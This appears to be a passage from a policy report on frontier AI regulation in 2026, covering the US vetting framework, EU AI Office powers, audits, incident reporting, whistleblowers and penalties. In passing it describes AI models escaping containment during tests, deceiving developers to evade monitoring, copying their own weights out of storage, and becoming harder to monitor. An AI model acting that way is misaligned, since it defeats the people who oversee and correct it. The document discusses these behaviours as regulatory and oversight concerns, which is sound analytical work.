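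Developers don't have to apply for a license and can release a model without asking permission, so "licensing" is too strong as a legal description, but it fairly describes the pressure on companies. After June, any developer with a very capable model knew that the government could stop its sale at short notice, which made refusing to cooperate risky. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the public never saw the criteria and calls for Congress to write the rules.

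The episode also weakens the claim that the federal government can do nothing about a bad test result. However, export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that might escape from its developer's laboratory in California.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the agencies had finished the details of the voluntary framework on time but wouldn't disclose them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what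 outsiders didn't know.

Based on the order, the framework should contain rules for protecting a model while the government has it and for choosing trusted partners. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one leaked detail, an exemption for cheaper models with open weights. This would spare small developers some work, but it would be a mistake to exempt any open model that is very good at hacking.

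The government has said little about its reasons for secrecy. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, the official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A better argument would have been that a document on how agencies store unreleased models and guard against insiders might help a foreign spy plan a theft.

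That argument supports blacking out some pages, but it doesn't justify keeping the public from knowing who may become a trusted partner or whether a company can dispute a decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Other objections concern who gains from the secrecy. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, but the preview largely left out open-source developers, as Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A small company may therefore not know what the government will expect of it until late in a project. American allies also lack details, and Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The AI Now Institute complained in *The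 New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that, judging by the leaks, the framework misses many of the main safety concerns.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes a compromise. Liu's main concern is that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, while the benchmark stayed classified. The arrangement would take some time and money, but it would address most of the complaints without giving attackers anything useful.

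### The AI Office's power to evaluate models

In the EU, a provider can't refuse an evaluation that the AI Act allows. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is obeying the Act, if the documents the office has requested don't settle the matter. The office may also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate its systemic risks.

The Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its tests and safeguards. The Commission can then demand access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send the model questions, or through other technical means, including the source code. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk,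 the Commission can require the provider to reduce it or take the model off the market.

The AI Office may evaluate a model after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model below the compute threshold belongs under the stricter rules. The alert must give facts and reasons. The AI Office doesn't have to act on an alert, but ignoring one would be hard to defend if an accident followed.

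These powers are much stronger than CAISI's, but they will often apply later. CAISI regularly tests models before public release. The AI Office has no duty to do so, and the July break-ins showed that its authority before release is in dispute.

API access may also be too limited for some tests. Testers can use an API to find out whether a model answers questions about viruses, but they may need to train the model further or examine its internal workings to find out whether it is hiding an ability. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 probably allows the Commission to request this deeper access, but a provider could argue that less access would be enough.

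### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

Testing before release in the EU therefore comes mainly from the Code of Practice. Signatories must test a model themselves and also have outside evaluators test it for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and good enough security to handle confidential information.

A company can do without outsiders if its model is no more dangerous than a safe reference model, or if it looked early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

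The second exception is understandable, since very few people can test whether a model would help build a nuclear weapon, and many of them work for governments. But a company has little incentive to search hard for outside evaluators. The AI Office can check whether it did, because the company must explain in its report on the model why it had none. When a company does use outside evaluators, the Office normally receives their reports too, so the company can't easily hide an unfavourable one.

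A bad result from an outsider obliges the signatory to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable, but the outsider has no veto.

After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, as well as to its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards, if these exist. This helps find dangers that nobody thought to test for before launch.

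### Illinois's annual audits

Under Illinois SB 315, an auditor checks whether a large frontier developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, including whether it has followed its own framework. This differs from testing a model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes these audits as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

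The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has these rules on auditors:

- They must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.
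- They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The law doesn't name any.

Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a conclusion critical of the developer months later.

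The final report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material failures. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

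These officials can ask for further access, but the law lets the developer keep its permitted redactions. Illinois may therefore know less about a failed audit than the AI Office knows about an ordinary risk assessment. A bad report doesn't stop a release, but it gives the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit and gives journalists and customers a reason to ask questions.

A company with a vague framework could still pass easily, but the auditor would have to describe the company's controls in detail, so a reader might notice how weak they were.

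### Is there anyone to do the audits?

A common objection to compulsory audits is that no mature profession exists to carry them out. Financial auditors have exams, licences, detailed standards and a long record of court cases about negligence. Frontier AI has a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test models for dangerous abilities. They don't always agree on methods, and they depend on developers for access. No equally settled standards exist for judging whether a company properly tested if its model could help someone develop biological weapons.

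If Illinois's audit requirement takes effect before competent auditors are available, developers may hire large consulting firms that know how to inspect paperwork but can't tell a good safety test from a poor one. A clean report from such a firm could be worse than none, because the public would trust it. The law also lets developers choose their auditors, which gives audit firms a commercial reason to report favorably. Arthur Andersen, a fully qualified accounting firm, had the same incentive when it audited the energy company Enron before Enron's collapse in 2001.

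One reply is that a profession grows when the law creates work for it. American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory audits for public companies, but accountants didn't adopt their first general auditing standards until the late 1940s. This was partly a response to a scandal at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors had failed to notice that much of its inventory didn't exist. Illinois has also given the industry about 18 months to prepare.

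The history supports the claim that demand creates auditors, but accountants improved by learning from frauds that cost investors money. For AI auditors, the equivalent failure could be an epidemic, so they would need another way to find their mistakes, such as having a second team repeat part of an audit.

Another reply is that much of the auditing work is ordinary. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, whether the results reached the right executive and whether anyone changed a threshold shortly before a launch. Firms that inspect computer security already do similar work, and the Illinois law allows them to hire specialists for the technical parts.

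This is convincing for most of the checklist, but not for the quality of the tests, which matters most for catastrophic risk. CAISI would be a natural body to write standards for test quality, since it is part of NIST and already tests the same models. It would need more money and a permanent director, and have to start publishing again.

The EU's code excuses companies that can't find experts. Illinois's audit rules have no such exception, so a developer in 2028 will have to hire an auditor, and may have to settle for a poor one if good ones are scarce. Requiring audits anyway is probably better than waiting for the profession to mature, provided that the published reports are detailed enough for outsiders to recognise a poor audit.

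## Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

Illinois's auditors will visit only once a year, so regulators also rely on developers to report accidents and on employees to speak up when a company does not disclose a danger.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Act's term is "serious incident". The definition, reproduced in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

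- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to count as a serious incident under this definition, but some harm must already have happened. A model lying to its developer, or trying to escape and failing, is not alone a serious incident.

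The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes a little further and sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt. These include theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out of secure storage. A provider could argue that a theft without further harm isn't a serious incident under the Act, but the AI Office could reply that losing the weights is itself serious harm to property.

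The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but their reports on serious incidents must include any related patterns they have noticed, such as data on earlier near misses.

SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

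1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

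Only the deception clause applies when nobody has been harmed. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, which is sensible because the developers that test hardest would otherwise have the most to report. But a model can evade control without deceiving anyone, for instance through a network connection that an engineer forgot to close. California doesn't require developers to report that unless someone is hurt.

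SB 53's reporting rules leave a large gap. The July 2026 break-ins are not known to have injured anyone, so the law probably required a report only if the models had deceived their own developers. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it the following month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The California legislature amended the bill to limit some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the State Assembly.

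The New York State Senate's original RAISE bill had a broader term than California's, "safety incident", for certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which would have included some near misses. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with California's term and definition in the final law.

Aviation is a good argument for the broader version. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported close calls to a programme run by NASA, usually without risking a penalty for honest mistakes. Close calls are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. Learning from them matters even more if the first real accident could be a catastrophe. But AI models misbehave in small ways all the time, so a duty to report every near miss would overwhelm the regulator. New York's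 original wording dealt with this by requiring evidence of a higher risk.

### Deadlines and recipients

Signatories of the Code of Practice send their first report to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
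| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies probably get more time to report a death than a break-in because a stolen model or a failing power grid can do more damage every day, so the authorities need to act sooner.

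A provider that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, has no fixed number of days to report a serious incident, but Article 55 requires it to report "without undue delay" (European Union, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission also wants providers to track and record warning signs in advance, because these are often scattered and easily lost by the time a provider learns of an incident, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

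Providers of high-risk systems, such as the hiring tool from Lyon, have a separate reporting duty under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act. This duty will matter mainly once the postponed rules for those systems take effect.

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. From January 2027, New York will require them to report to the new office in its Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so developers can't delay the deadline with a long internal inquiry.

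Both states also require developers to report a critical safety incident to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding that it could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

A federal system could eventually replace these arrangements. Under a draft bill from June 2026, developers would report safety incidents to CAISI's director, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

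#### A theft followed by a death

Suppose a large developer that has signed the code discovers on 1 March 2027 that thieves have copied the weights of its best model. The thieves remove the safeguards and use the model to hack a patient's insulin pump. The patient dies on 7 March, and the developer learns the same day that its model was involved.

| What the developer learns | EU | California | New York |
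|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: theft of the weights | AI Office by 6 March | No report required | No report required |
| 7 March: a death caused with the stolen model | AI Office by 17 March | Office of Emergency Services by 22 March | Department of Financial Services by 10 March |
| 7 March: more deaths are imminent | No separate deadline | Police or another suitable authority by 8 March | Police or another suitable authority by 8 March |

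The AI Office hears about the theft before anyone dies, but the two states may not hear until afterwards. The 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident, and the theft isn't one until it has hurt someone. On a literal reading, a developer that learned on 3 March that the thieves were planning an attack would have no duty under either state law to warn anybody. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but preventing the death would depend on their choosing to do so.

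### Protection for employees

#### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who report a breach to their employer or to an authority and have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If the employer then dismisses them, it has to prove it had another good reason.

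Whistleblowers can go to the press only in some cases, for example if the authority fails to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

The AI Office opened its own channel for reports in November 2025, which people can use anonymously. During the channel's first eight months, someone who used it to report a breach of the AI Act could not count on the directive's protection against dismissal.

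The directive only protects reports of broken rules, so it doesn't cover warnings about dangers that are legal. This is less of a problem for the most capable models, because Article 55 requires their providers to reduce systemic risks, and an employee who sees a company ignoring a serious one can usually report that as a breach. The code also lists not retaliating against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks as one example of a healthy safety culture.

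#### California and New York

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate the problem.

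A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting concerns or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and pass the reports to directors every quarter, leaving out any director whom a report accuses.

If a covered employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can also order a temporary remedy before the trial, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence.

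Other employees rely on an older California law. It protects people who report violations to the government or within their company, but not those who report serious dangers that break no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. An engineer in the sales department who noticed that a model could help make a weapon might therefore have no protection. But the institute's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the older law now also covers any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, such as a company's failure to follow its own safety framework.

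Critics think SB 53 covers too few people. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* calls the covered group "ambiguously defined" and objects that employees have to risk their livelihoods to report a possible catastrophe. Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts expensive lawsuits over what employees can recover. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

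The objection about coverage is the most serious, because people outside a safety team often notice a danger first, and they shouldn't need a lawyer to find out whether they are protected.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. New York's general labour law partly fills the gap by protecting employees in any job who tell a manager or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

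#### The proposed federal law

U.S. senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, serious dangers from AI, or security flaws that could let someone steal AI technology. Employers could not make them sign these rights away. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

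### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups disputing the allegation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

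Chan (2026) reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also feared the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

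OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control what information leaves it, even when it goes to a trusted evaluator, since a document that reveals too much could help someone steal a model. But a confidentiality rule also gives the company a convenient reason to remove a troublesome employee.

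#### Does the law protect talking to an evaluator?

If California law governs their contracts, the three could well be covered employees, but SB 53 probably doesn't protect what they told METR, because METR is a private organisation and neither an authority nor a manager at OpenAI. The older California law has the same limitation.

They would have a better case if they had raised the same concerns with their managers and could show that this contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information. Another possible argument is that if OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to give evaluators certain information, an employee who complained to a manager that the company was withholding it would be reporting a violation of SB 53.

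European law might not help much more. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes disclosures to an employer, to a government body and to the public, and treats disclosures to any other relevant person outside the company as public. The directive protects public disclosures only under strict conditions, and a confidential conversation with an evaluator may not even qualify as public.

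The gap is awkward because both the EU's code and Illinois's law depend on outsiders learning what a company knows. Employees who fear dismissal will tell outsiders as little as possible. Legislators could protect employees who talk to evaluators the company has hired, as long as the information concerns the evaluators' work and the evaluators must keep it confidential. The company could still punish an employee who sent the same information to a newspaper or a competitor.

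In another case, a former xAI engineer sued in June 2026, claiming the company had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about the safety of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The case may show how California courts treat such disputes.

### What the public can learn

As of early December 2026, none of these laws had yet required an authority to publish figures on the reports it had received. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. New York's first summary is due a year later. The EU's code has no similar requirement for the AI Office.

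The two states will publish only anonymous totals, without anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. Both states exempt the original reports from public records laws, so journalists can't use those laws to obtain them. California's legislature argued that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

That is a good reason to keep a report secret while thieves still have a model, but a weaker one two years later. NASA's aviation programme removes names from its reports and publishes many of the accounts so that other pilots can learn what went wrong. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder with AI, since so few companies make frontier models that readers could often guess which one was involved. California could still describe the cause of an incident and how the developer fixed it once the danger had passed, because other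 developers would learn almost nothing about preventing incidents from a yearly total.

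## Orders, fines and liability

In the EU, the Commission can order a company to change a model or take it off the market, and it can fine the largest companies billions of euros. No American regulator has comparable powers under a law written for AI. State attorneys general can sue developers for fairly small penalties, and the federal government has to apply laws that Congress passed for other purposes. People harmed by AI can also sue for damages in both places.

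### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office has had formal powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. However, its "first tool of choice" is a technical compliance dialogue, in which officials review a company's tests and safeguards with its staff, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

If talks aren't enough, the office can formally request documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. A company that ignores the request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it still doesn't answer (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). An incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

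The office can then evaluate the model itself. After that, the Commission can use Article 93 to demand that a provider reduce a risk, restrict who may use the model, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The Act calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-founded concern. The clause on withdrawal requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it would let the Commission order a withdrawal without evaluating the model first. That would be useful in an emergency, but the Court of Justice would probably want strong evidence for such a drastic order.

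A company can also offer to fix a problem, and under the AI Act the Commission can make that promise legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding that they broke the law. An AI developer might promise, for example, to test its agents only on computers with no internet connection. Such a promise could take effect much sooner than a fine that the company challenges in court.

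A withdrawal order works best on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since nobody can recall published weights. The order also applies only in the EU, so the company could keep selling the model elsewhere.

### European fines

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the company breached a safety duty, refused access to a model, misled officials or ignored an order. The company can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

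Before fining a company, the Commission must send it its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The amount depends on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it.

The 15 million euro figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros, since 3% of 500 million is 15 million. For a start-up with a turnover of 20 million euros, the theoretical maximum is three quarters of a year's revenue, though the fine must be proportionate.

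Other European rules have higher limits. A company that uses AI for a banned practice, such as social scoring, can face a fine of up to 7% of turnover or 35 million euros. The limit under the GDPR is 4% or 20 million euros. National authorities impose most of these fines, which can cause problems like the one that led a Rome court to annul Italy's fine against OpenAI. A developer can't escape the model rules by opening an office in another member state, because the Commission enforces them across the EU.

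### Staff and money

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament in a reply before the enforcement powers began that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people.

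More enforcement may be coming. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission had advertised about 40 contract positions in two units, so many of the new staff had probably not started when enforcement began.

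The office has had trouble hiring before. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two AI Office employees had left that year for the British AI Security Institute. The article also compared the institute's initial £100 million with the AI Office's €46.5 million. Relative to their duties, the gap is even wider, because the institute mainly does research and testing, while the AI Office also has to enforce a law.

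Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned in May 2026 that the office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. In the autumn, the German conservative Axel Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

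The Commission can reasonably answer that it doesn't have to do everything itself, since outside experts can carry out evaluations and the scientific panel can raise alerts. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* also announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, by 2027.

Forty specialists are probably enough to send good questions and read the answers. If ten companies sell models with systemic risk, there are four specialists per company to cover weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The team would struggle to run several deep evaluations at once, especially if a company contested every step. According to The Next Web, the office and its evaluators also had difficulty getting access to some models, including Mythos, before August. The new powers should solve that problem, but they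 don't give the specialists more time.

### The first four months of enforcement

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office's formal powers began |
| 24 August | It sent its first formal requests for information |
| By 9 October | The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the July break-ins |
| 14 October | Virkkunen said in Dublin that enforcement had started |
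| 4 December | Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month |

The AI Office titled its August requests "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, calls that title misleading and says the office expected providers to have their documents ready. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties to test and secure those models.

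Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She didn't name the companies that received requests. Some providers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

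More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that the EU had asked dozens of companies for information after a series of incidents. Most of those companies were probably the ones asked about copyright, so the number is a poor guide to how many had to explain their safety practices.

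OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin. By 9 October the Commission had demanded more information from both companies, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, according to Uuk's November newsletter.

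The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This matters beyond the break-ins, because a developer that can no longer tell what its model is doing may not notice the next escape, and the AI Office would then receive no report of it.

Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that the decision on formal investigations could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had announced no evaluation, order or fine under the rules for general-purpose models. Lawyers still disagreed about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

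If the answers are unsatisfactory, several civil society groups want the Commission to move on to evaluations, and then to fines and removal from the market. Four months is not long by the Commission's standards, though. Christoph uses its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a guide. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, a few months after the law began to apply to the largest platforms. Two years later it fined X 120 million euros, its first fine under that law.

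An AI developer may replace its best model several times in two years. A fine would still punish the company and warn others, but it would come too late to change how anyone used the model. For the July break-ins, the Commission would do better to seek binding commitments on how the companies contain their tests, and decide about fines later. If the companies agreed, commitments would also be quicker, because nobody would have to wait for the Court of Justice to decide how far the Act reaches.

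### American penalties

#### The states

California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. A large frontier developer can face this penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

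New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. Governor Hochul's amendments cut these limits by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. Illinois's attorney general enforces SB 315 and from 2028 will have audit reports to use as evidence.

None of the three laws expressly gives an official the power to stop a model's release. California's attorney general could perhaps use the state's unfair competition law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. Nobody has tried this against a frontier developer, and the court would first have to find a violation. A company that released a dangerous model while following a weak framework might not have committed one.

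California does not appear to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In the best-known accusation, made in February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards promised in its own framework. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Such a dispute is hard for an attorney general to win, because a company can argue that an unclear sentence in its framework meant something less demanding. New York's law doesn't apply until January 2027.

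#### The federal government

No federal law gives an agency a general power to block the release of a dangerous model. CAISI can test only models that developers agree to share. According to The Next Web, a pending bipartisan bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train.

The US government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how broadly an older law can be applied. The controls took two models off the market, probably faster than the EU's AI Office could have. But export controls are poorly suited to dangers unrelated to foreign access.

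The FTC could treat a broken safety promise as a deceptive business practice. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it would seek an order and pursue a fine only if the company later broke that order. This would be a slow way to deal with a model that was already helping criminals.

### The price of a violation

Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual revenue and breaks one safety rule in each place:

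| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.2 billion | 3% |
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.0025% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.0075% |

The maximum European fine equals about 11 days of the company's revenue, and the maximum Californian penalty about 13 minutes. To reach the European total, California would have to prove 1,200 violations, each deserving the full penalty. A developer is very unlikely to commit that many in one release, though it could commit several, for example by skipping a promised test and then publishing a false summary of it.

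Now suppose the company would earn an extra $300 million by skipping some tests and launching a few weeks early. A company that cared only about money would compare this with the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In California it would still gain $299 million even if the penalty were certain. In the EU, the maximum fine would make the early launch unprofitable if the chance of paying it were above 25%:

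**0.25 × $1.2 billion = $300 million**

However, the Commission rarely imposes the maximum. A fine the size of X's, roughly $140 million, would not outweigh the gain even if the company were certain to pay it. The EU's higher ceiling therefore deters companies only if they believe the Commission would use a large part of it.

Besides leading to fines, a lawsuit by California's attorney general could reveal embarrassing internal emails and drive away customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in late 2026, and investors would want to know about a serious violation. These pressures make SB 53 more effective than its fines alone would make it, at least for a company that needs the public's trust. They would do much less to restrain a developer that was short of money and desperate to catch up.

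### Liability in Europe

Regulators' fines don't compensate victims. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority but doesn't give them a right to damages, so a victim has to rely on liability law.

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. A victim usually has to prove that the defendant's fault caused the harm, which is difficult if the cause lies inside a model. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

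The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Voss, who had led the Parliament's work on the proposal, complains that the Commission has neglected AI liability since the start of its term. Other members have proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act, according to Uuk.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

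The directive also makes that proof easier:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses.
- A court can presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- If the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its effect, a court can presume either one as long as it is likely.

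The manufacturer can try to disprove each presumption. These rules do part of the work that the AI Liability Directive was meant to do.

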